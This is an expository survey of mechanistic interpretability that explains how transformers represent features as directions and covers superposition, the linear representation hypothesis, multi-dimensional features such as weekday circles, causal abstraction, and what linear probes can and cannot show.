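# Evidence that large language models learn compact, causal features in their intermediate layers

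## What a feature is, and what would count as evidence for one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Between input and output, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers get their meaning from training, not from the model's developers, who mostly do not know what they mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. They often claim that the activations contain features, such as the truth of a statement or the language of a text, that occupy a very small share of the available dimensions and that researchers can alter to change the model's output.

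To judge whether that holds for a given feature, we need to define "feature" and distinguish between several things an experiment might show. Both require a rough picture of how a language model works.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Almost every language model in wide use is a transformer, and a short example shows how one works. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) ask why a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" and not "have". The last word is plural, so on its own it would suggest "have".

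The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (Suppose each of the five words here is one token.) The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers to process them, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a vocabulary size of 128,000 tokens for the whole family.

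Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to in two steps. First, the attention block moves information between positions. At each position, each of its several heads computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there (after multiplying them by learned matrices) and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one (14,336 numbers in Llama's case), applies a nonlinear function to each number, such as setting the negative ones to zero, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers, and adds the result to the stream.

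In the example, the information that the subject is singular enters at "A report", but the model predicts the verb at "Impressionists". Only attention moves information between positions, so some attention head has to carry the noun's grammatical number forward if the model is to predict "has" because the subject is singular.

Because the blocks only ever add, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, can write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving aside a rescaling step:

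h(ℓ) = h(0) + A(1) + F(1) + … + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and A(k) and F(k) are the vectors that the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer k add. Whatever layer 5 adds is still present at layer 20 unless a block in between adds its negative.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If "has" scores 2 points above "have", it is about 7.4 times as likely. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

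A model's first few layers mostly encode the input token, and its last few mostly select the output token. The intermediate layers are the ones between, with no sharp boundary at either end. If the model represents whether a statement is true, it probably does so in these layers, because no single token in the statement is true or false, and the next token may have nothing to do with its truth.

### Features and directions

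*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The term is clearest when it refers only to the content, so that a feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the activations represent. Researchers most often propose that the vehicle is a direction in activation space.

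A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and a feature is measured by how far an activation extends along its direction. In a three-dimensional example, the activation is h = (2, 1, −1) and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products gives how far h extends along v: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2.0.

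Ablation removes the direction v from h by subtracting 2v, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, −1). The reading along v is then 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Steering strengthens the feature by adding a multiple of v. Adding 3v to the original h gives (3.8, 3.4, −1) and raises the reading from 2.0 to 5.0.

To see what happens to other directions in the meantime, let w = (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to v, and u = (1, 0, 0), which is not.

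| Activation | Reading along v | Reading along w | Reading along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (2, 1, −1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| v removed: (0.8, −0.6, −1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3v added: (3.8, 3.4, −1) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Both operations leave anything along w unchanged but shift anything along u together with v. This matters in real models because they may store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, an idea called superposition. If they do, pushing on one feature always disturbs some others slightly.

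The size of a reading means different things for different features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, in which a large reading means that the model represents the input as strongly involving furriness. Being the Golden Gate Bridge does not come in degrees, so the size of a reading along a Golden Gate Bridge direction indicates how centrally the text concerns the bridge. Similarly, a higher reading along a truth direction need not mean that a statement is truer.

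A feature is compact if it is represented by one direction, a few dimensions or a few sparse units, out of the thousands available. A compact feature can still involve many coordinates. The direction v above uses two of the three coordinates, and a single direction in Llama-3.1-8B can easily use all 4,096.

A feature is causal if changing it alone changes the output in the way its meaning predicts. The standard measure is the indirect effect, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail. Researchers run the model on an input and record a number computed from the output, such as the score of "has" minus the score of "have". They then run the same input again with one internal component set to a different value, such as the value it takes on "Reports about the Impressionists", and record the number again. The difference between the two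 results is that component's indirect effect. If a direction carries grammatical number, moving the activation along it from singular to plural should raise the score of "have" relative to "has". A large effect is not enough, because a large enough change in a random direction will also alter the output. The output must change as predicted, and unrelated behaviour should stay the same.

The criteria "compact" and "causal" also have to be applied together. Mueller and colleagues note that everything the model computes passes through each full layer, so replacing a layer's whole output with its output for another input makes the model give the answer to that other input. This intervention is causal but teaches us almost nothing, whereas getting the same result by changing one dimension in 4,096 would be a discovery.

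### Why single neurons are poor units

The simplest direction is a single coordinate, or one neuron. It would be convenient if features lined up with neurons, because there are few enough neurons for a computer to go through them all. The feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B contain 32 × 14,336 = 458,752. In the ideal case Barez and colleagues describe, a neuron has a large activation at the word "blue" and an activation near zero elsewhere, and changing it affects blue-related output.

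Some neurons come close to having a single role. Mueller and colleagues cite a translation model in which interventions confirmed that individual neurons handle tense, gender or number. More typically, a neuron responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the same observation. It describes a system for explaining neurons that splits each neuron's behaviour into several separate patterns, and applies it to three open-source models. An observer cannot tell from a high activation in such a neuron which pattern is present, and intervening on the neuron changes all of them together.

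There is a more basic reason to doubt that individual coordinates of the residual stream are features. In the middle of a feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes those coordinates special. The residual stream has no such function. One could rotate its axes, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with completely different coordinates but exactly the same behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate to mean anything.

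*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) therefore argued that linear combinations of neurons are a better unit, and found its combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active units out of a large learned dictionary. There are infinitely many such combinations, so nobody can check them all, and any method that searches for them has to fit parameters that were not part of the model. Mueller and colleagues warn that the result may be less faithful to the original model than its own neurons. The case against neurons may also be weaker than it looked a few years ago. Barez and colleagues point to recent findings that the wide middle layer of the feed-forward block is more interpretable as it stands. Those findings apply to neurons in the strict sense, not to the coordinates of the residual stream.

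### Readable, used, unique

A report that a model "encodes" truth at layer 15 could mean any of four things, and the reader has to work out which. It might mean that an observer can read the truth of a statement from the activations, or that the model itself uses that information. It might also mean that the reported direction is the right description of how the model represents truth, or even the only one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. That count depends on reading verbs like "encodes" as causal, and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its experiments.

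Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, show whether the property is readable. Sparse autoencoders and the lenses that translate activations into vocabulary tokens also show only this, unless researchers use them to alter the activations. Testing whether the model uses the property requires interventions such as ablation, steering and activation patching (copying an activation from one run into another). Circuit tracing, which maps how features act on one another, relies on these interventions for confirmation. Showing that a description is unique requires theory about when only one could fit the data, along with checks on whether different datasets and methods find the same direction.

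The three-dimensional example shows how a probe can detect a property in a coordinate that has no effect on the output. Suppose later layers respond only to the reading along v, but the third coordinate happens to be high for true statements, perhaps because the true statements in the dataset use more common words. A probe on the third coordinate would then separate true statements from false ones perfectly, even though changing that coordinate would not change the output.

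A successful intervention can also mislead. Adding 3 to h along u = (1, 0, 0) gives (5, 1, −1). The reading along v rises from 2.0 to 3.8, so the output changes, and an experimenter who had only tried u might conclude that the model uses u, when u works only because it overlaps with v. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe a working steering vector as a control handle. Claiming that the model has an internal variable for the concept would call for further evidence that the same direction works on other kinds of input and leaves other concepts alone.

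Researchers disagree about how widely a feature has to work. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the system uses the information to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying the definition to one task, because a representation should explain behaviour across the range of tasks where the property is relevant. The objection seems right for a feature like truth. If a direction flips a model's answers in one prompt format but does nothing in another, its effect is real, but calling it "truth" would overstate what it represents.

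Negative results are also hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues report that when a researcher disables one attention head, others sometimes compensate. An ablation that has no effect therefore does not prove that the model did not use the component.

Uniqueness is the hardest of the three to establish. Other researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make it the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. The model may represent the concept in several layers, or in more than one dimension. If the representation has more than one dimension, Joshi and colleagues observe, probes trained on different datasets may find different directions, each a valid but partial view of the same structure. They suggest that this matters less for steering, which may need only the right subspace,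 than for editing a piece of knowledge, which requires identifying the individual elements within that subspace.

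## Theory: why features might be directions, and when one direction is not enough

A transformer's design doesn't require it to represent each feature as a direction, but the main argument that it will starts from how its blocks read the residual stream. Every block first multiplies the stream by a matrix, so a neuron's first step is to compute a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, which measures the stream along a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that a neuron can pick up a feature in this one step if earlier layers have written it along a direction. A more complicated format would take several layers to decode. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, base their argument for directions on the data, assuming that hidden yes-or-no variables generate the text.

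Both arguments make it likely that features are directions, but neither proves anything about a particular model. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has uses for many more features than that. Superposition allows far more features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions (0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are parallel) is typically about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.016 for n = 4,096, and the number of directions that can be mutually perpendicular to within a fixed small tolerance grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features' readings interfere with one another.

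### When sharing a dimension pays

To find out when a network accepts that price, Elhage and colleagues built one small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for a feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m numbers, fewer than n, by computing h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild x:

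x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, b is a list of learned offsets, and column i of W is the direction that the network gives to feature i. Training lowers the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Two features and one dimension are enough to show the trade-off. The network can use the dimension for feature 1 and always output the average value of feature 2 (W = [1, 0]), or it can represent the two features in opposite directions (W = [1, −1], with b = 0). With opposite directions, if only feature 1 is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, both correct. If both features are active, at 0.8 and 0.3, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, both wrong. Sharing the dimension therefore causes errors only when both features are active. For two equally important features, the expected losses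 are as follows.

| Chance that each feature is active (1 − S) | Loss if feature 2 gets no direction | Loss if both share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 57% (4/7) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The gain depends on the ReLU. Without it, the output for feature 2 in the first case would be −0.8 instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

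Their trained networks matched this. A network with five dimensions and 20 features that were always active kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, starting with the less important ones, at first in opposed pairs. In a network with five features and two dimensions, four features formed two opposed pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five formed a pentagon at 90%. When the experimenters varied sparsity and importance in small steps, an extra feature jumped between having no direction, sharing one and having one to itself.

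Superposition can happen in the toy model, and the reasons are clear, but this doesn't establish that it happens in Llama. The toy model's designers built the conditions for superposition into the data, with features that are sparse, outnumber the dimensions, and occur independently. In language, features often occur together. French text, for example, tends to mention French places. Such features interfere with each other more often, which gives a real model reasons to arrange them differently. The toy model also only has to reconstruct its input, whereas a language model has to compute something from it. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the tidy polygons are partly a quirk of the toy model.

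In the toy model, the experimenter also has the complete list of features, which nobody has for a language model. I expect this difference to matter more in practice for everything that follows. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions. Researchers have used the name for at least three ideas: that pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" differ by parallel vectors, that a linear probe can read a concept, and that adding a vector can change it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the hypothesis in a way that connects all three.

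They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, the pairs include ("king", "queen") and ("man", "woman"). Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable because every combination of gender and language has a word: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because an English word cannot change into French and Russian at once.

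In its last step, the model gives each token y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), where λ(x) is the final vector for the context x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of y. A concept has a direction γ̄ in the unembedding space if the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on are all positive multiples of γ̄. Given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are λ(x)ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")), which is a positive multiple of λ(x)ᵀγ̄. The direction γ̄ therefore works as a probe without any training. Unlike γ̄, a trained probe for gender might pick up on French if French text were mostly about men.

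The input side starts with pairs of contexts (such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,") that differ in the odds of one concept but not in the odds of any separable concept. If all such pairs differ along a common direction λ̄, then adding λ̄ to the final vector raises the probability of the target concept without changing the others, which is the aim of steering.

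To connect the two sides, Park and colleagues had to decide how to measure angles. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the model's probabilities the same. But it can turn the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. Training sees only the probabilities, so it gives no reason to trust the ordinary angle. Their solution is a causal inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Assuming that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals little about one concept through its value on another, they arrive at

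⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩ = γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. The input-side direction is then λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. The formula involves a choice, since a whole family of inner products meets their conditions and they have no principle for singling one out.

They tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, including four language pairs. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the words in all pairs but one, then measured how well the remaining pair's difference aligned with that average. The pairs aligned substantially better than random pairs of words for every concept except thing⇒part. The French⇒Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the male⇒female direction did not. Adding the male⇒female direction after "Long live the" made "queen"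 the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Across their test contexts, adding it did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

This is good evidence about the last layer. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers, where many nonlinear steps still separate a direction from the output. The method also covers only binary concepts that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes. A follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and tests more than 900 of them on Gemma and LLaMA-3.

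The perpendicular angles are weaker evidence than the other results. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the follow-up's code on emotion words, nonsense categories and a random, untrained unembedding matrix. It found near-perpendicular directions in every case, even for joy and sadness, which ought to point in opposite directions. Measuring angles with the causal inner product is the same as whitening the token vectors (multiplying them by Cov(γ)^(−1/2)) and then measuring ordinary angles. Whitening spreads the vectors out as evenly as possible, and in thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. This objection doesn't apply to the word-pair results, which have random pairs as a baseline, or to the steering results, which concern the model's output.

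Superposition causes a different difficulty, because no inner product can make more than d directions perpendicular in d dimensions. If independent concepts outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps one direction per concept, allows this overlap, and analyses what happens when someone steers a particular input towards a concept. It treats the ideal path, the vector from the current activation to one that expresses the concept, as a sum of contributions from many concepts. For example, if two concepts contribute (2, 1) and (1, −1), their sideways parts cancel and the path is (3, 0).

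A steering vector estimated from other inputs will usually miss this path slightly. Its sideways part may reinforce the target concept or its competitors, so Gao and colleagues picture a cylinder around the path, divided into sectors where steering works easily and sectors where it stalls. They prove that the size of the sideways part is predictable but its sector is not, and report experiments on 100 concepts that fit this picture. The hypothesis therefore explains why the same vector works on one input and fails on another, but it can't be used to predict which will happen. Some variation would also be expected under any account in which directions overlap.

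### Days of the week do not fit on a line

The theory so far assigns each concept a single direction. This suits concepts with two poles, but it fits the days of the week poorly because they form a cycle, with Sunday as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether models have features that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

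A two-dimensional cloud of points could be two ordinary features side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like dog breeds that each have their own direction. A full circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing the horizontal one narrows the vertical one to at most two values, and any straight line meets the circle in at most two points, a negligible share of the whole. Seven exact points on a circle would fail the strict test, because a line through two of them splits those two off as a one-dimensional part. In practice, Engels and colleagues use graded scores, on which seven tight clusters can still do well.

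They searched for such features by grouping similar units of sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 groups on a combined irreducibility score. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months.

To test whether models use the circles, the experimenters set problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 day problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task, solving only 8 and 10. In Llama and Mistral, the experimenters found a plane in which the activations at the day or month token form a circle. They moved the activation in that plane to the position of a different day or month and set everything outside the plane to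 its average. They then compared the model's score for the original answer with its score for the answer implied by the new position.

In early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the entire layer. At layer 8 of Mistral, on the day problems, the new answer led by 2.58 points on average, or odds of about 13 to 1. The plane that the sparse autoencoder found at layer 8 gave a lead of 2.01 points at that layer and 2.32 at layer 6. The plane fitted by the probe at layer 8 only brought the two answers about level when used at layer 6, so the autoencoder's plane appears to be more stable across layers.

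The experiment establishes that two dimensions carry enough information about the day to determine the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model calculates with the circle, because any two coordinates that identify the day would pass the same test. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the calculation itself in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same base-10 machinery as for other sums, and then converts 14 to February. The months do lie on a circle in this model, but the addition does not depend on it.

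A circle of points also doesn't mean that the positions between them represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

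Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2. Activations in later layers changed little when it was near a day and rapidly when it was between days. When the model was uncertain between two days, the activation moved towards the centre but stayed close to one day's angle. These results fit seven separate states better than a continuous ring. They caution that the weekday tokens in the vocabulary account for much of the step pattern, and that seven states are unsurprising for a concept with only seven values.

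Quantities with many ordered values may well behave differently. Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the length of the current line of text along a curve. If the curve bends suitably, a single neuron's weighted sum can peak at 40 characters, whereas along a straight line it could only rise or only fall with the count. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a general theory of such shapes, known as manifolds, which relates the geometry of the activations to the structure of the feature.

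A feature can need more than one direction and still be compact. A circle takes up two dimensions out of thousands, and changing those two was enough to change the model's answer. Engels and colleagues restate superposition to allow for this. In their version, an activation is a sum of a few active features, each with its own small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. They found few interpretable examples besides the calendar circles and could not tell whether others were absent or their method had missed them, so it is still unclear how often a feature needs more than one dimension. Compactness also depends on whether we count dimensions or sparse autoencoder units, because an autoencoder tends to use many units to cover a single two-dimensional circle.

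### Matching a network to an algorithm

Two algorithms for month arithmetic can have the same inputs and outputs. One adds directly on a circle of twelve, and the other adds in base 10 and then converts the result. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network counts as carrying out one algorithm rather than the other. It requires an algorithm with named intermediate variables and a map from the network's activations to the values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if setting a variable to a new value in the algorithm gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the activations.

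For August plus six, the base-10 algorithm has an intermediate value of 14. Replacing its last digit with the 9 from another sum gives 19, so the answer should become July. The circular algorithm has no last digit to replace. If transplanting the part of the activation that the map assigns to the last digit makes the network answer "July", that result favours base-10 addition.

Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can be any function, almost any algorithm can be matched to any network. Roughly, as long as the activations differ for every input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them, run the desired algorithm on it and label the result as the network's "variable". The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. They obtained perfect matches even on language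 models with random, untrained weights.

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, which cannot run the algorithm themselves. This restriction also fits the model's architecture. Each block begins by applying a linear map to the residual stream, so the next block can immediately use any variable that a linear map can find. However, a linear search will miss anything the model stores in a nonlinear format and unpacks over several layers.

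The cases above suggest that the reply is right but incomplete. Whitening is a linear operation, yet it produced nearly perpendicular concepts from an untrained matrix, so linear methods also need to be tested on a random network, where they should fail. The weekday and month planes also came from linear maps and passed a causal test, but the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B turned out to be base-10 addition. A linear map can show where the model keeps the month without showing how the model uses it. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, distinguish three levels of evidence that fit these cases well. Probes show associations, ablation and patching show the effects of interventions, and a claim about mechanism requires a prediction of what would happen under a different intervention. Joshi and colleagues ask for further evidence that a direction works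 on other kinds of input and leaves other concepts alone, which is one way to move beyond the second level.

Some ambiguity remains even with linear maps and good controls, because the matrix A changes every angle but no probability. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two models that differ only by A count as the same, the angle between two concepts is not a property of either model. The existence of a linear representation may be less ambiguous. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. Whether a concept such as French⇒Spanish has a direction can then have a single answer for all models that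 behave alike, although the angle between that direction and another still depends on how it is measured.

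## Probing: what can be read from each layer

If a model stores a feature along a direction, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates should recover the feature. A linear probe learns those weights from labelled examples. Probing takes little compute, because it needs only activations and labels and doesn't change the model.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 15 represents the sentiment of film reviews. She runs a few thousand labelled reviews through the model and saves the layer-15 activation at the last token of each. From there, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, follow a typical recipe. They fit the probe on 80% of the examples, test it on the other 20%, and repeat this for every layer. For an activation x, the probe's estimate of the probability that the review is positive is

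p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵀx))

where θ is the list of weights. With labels y of 1 for positive and 0 for negative, training looks for the θ that minimises

J(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2n) Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first part penalises confident mistakes. With x = (2, 1, −1) and θ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the weighted sum is 2.0 and p is 0.88, so the penalty is 0.13 if the review is positive and 2.13 if it is negative. The second part discourages large weights. This matters because the smallest dataset from Jin and colleagues has only 400 training examples, and a probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on that many examples.

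The score is either the accuracy on the test examples or the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). Test examples from the same dataset as the training examples share its quirks, so if the positive reviews happen to be longer, a probe that detects length will score well. A stricter test uses data constructed differently. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, and tested them on a separate synthetic set. The AUROC was 0.97 or 0.98 for all six models, which came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.

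A probe's low score does not prove that the information is absent, because the information may be in activations the probe did not read. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe reached 31.85%, barely better than chance. A probe with an attention step, which can combine information from many tokens, reached 87.98%.

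### Place and time in Llama-2

The best-known probing study of a large language model is from 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of places, people, artworks and news events to Meta's Llama-2 models and tried to read off where or when each belonged. They used the activation at the last token of the name. Because coordinates and dates are numbers, they replaced the logistic probe with ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

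W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A is an activation, and the matching row of Y is a latitude and longitude or a date. R² measures how well the probes predict Y, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The values below are for probes at 60% of the model's depth.

| Dataset | Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Error, 70B, region or period in training data | Error, 70B, region or period left out |
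|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

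Probe scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons scored only slightly higher than linear probes on world places (0.926 against 0.911 for the 70B model) and lower on New York. Adding a question about the place's location to the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably.

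Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a good map even if the model does not represent one. If the model only had a separate direction for each country, a probe could learn to add each country's latitude whenever its direction was active. This would put every place near the middle of its country, but the geography would come from the probe's training labels. To test for this, they trained probes with one country, state, borough or period left out, then applied them to the omitted data.

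The last two columns of the table give the proximity error, which is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to a name's true location than its own prediction is (guessing gives 0.5). Leaving out a whole period barely changed the error for dates. For places, the error roughly doubled in the world dataset and came close to 0.5 in the New York dataset. The probes tended to place an unseen country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real spatial feature, since a hierarchy of regional features that cuts across national borders could produce the same pattern.

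Neither the map nor the timeline is especially compact. When Gurnee and Tegmark limited the probe to the dimensions along which the activations vary most, it needed far fewer of them to put its predictions in roughly the right order than to get the values right. They suspect that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe needs extra dimensions to convert it into degrees and years.

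To find out whether the model uses any of this, they also looked for single neurons whose weights resemble the probe's direction. One such neuron in the 7B model correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They held its activation at several fixed values while the model completed "was written in 19" for a song, a film and a book, and the predicted decade changed for all three. They used nine other neurons in the same layer as a comparison.

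This shows that one neuron can affect a date. It is much weaker evidence that the model uses the timeline the probe found, because Gurnee and Tegmark did not move the activation along the probe's own direction. When they set the neuron to zero on Wikipedia text, eight of the ten predictions that worsened most were parts of titles or names, and only two were digits of a year. One of the space neurons had a more fitting effect, since several of the predictions that worsened most were the word "Europe". Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, but do not claim to have shown, that the model draws on these representations for inference.

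Later work has weakened some of these results and explained others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates the score that the words in a name would allow without any map. For example, a name that contains "Brooklyn" indicates roughly where the place is. At the scale of New York, the published scores are no evidence of a map beyond such cues. For dates, the paper reports how much of the possible improvement over the word-based baseline the probes achieved. The share was at least 0.75 for songs, films and books. For historical figures it was 0.46 in the 7B model and 0.58 in the 70B model, and for headlines it was 0.21 and 0.54. The activations therefore carry information about dates that the words alone don't reveal, although less of the score for headlines is due to the model than an R² of 0.564 suggests.

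*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for why maps form, tracing their geometry to regularities in how words occur together. It supports this with proofs for simple word-embedding models and experiments on larger models. The maps appear in the activations as curved sheets, and the additional dimensions they bend into make coordinates easy for a linear probe to read. This fits the finding that a handful of dimensions was not enough. A map can therefore arise as a by-product of text statistics, whether or not the model uses it.

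Experimenters have also tested whether models use spatial information in other settings. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to find a three-dimensional subspace for the positions of objects, then added vectors from that subspace, such as the one for "right", just before the model answered. The answers changed, and the paper concluded that the model uses the subspace. This is closer to the evidence of use that the 2023 study lacked, but the vector for "right" could also change answers just by making the word "right" more likely.

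### What a score has to beat

An accuracy of 97% is less impressive when the same probe can also learn meaningless labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always be tag 10 and "ran" tag 37. No language model has learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

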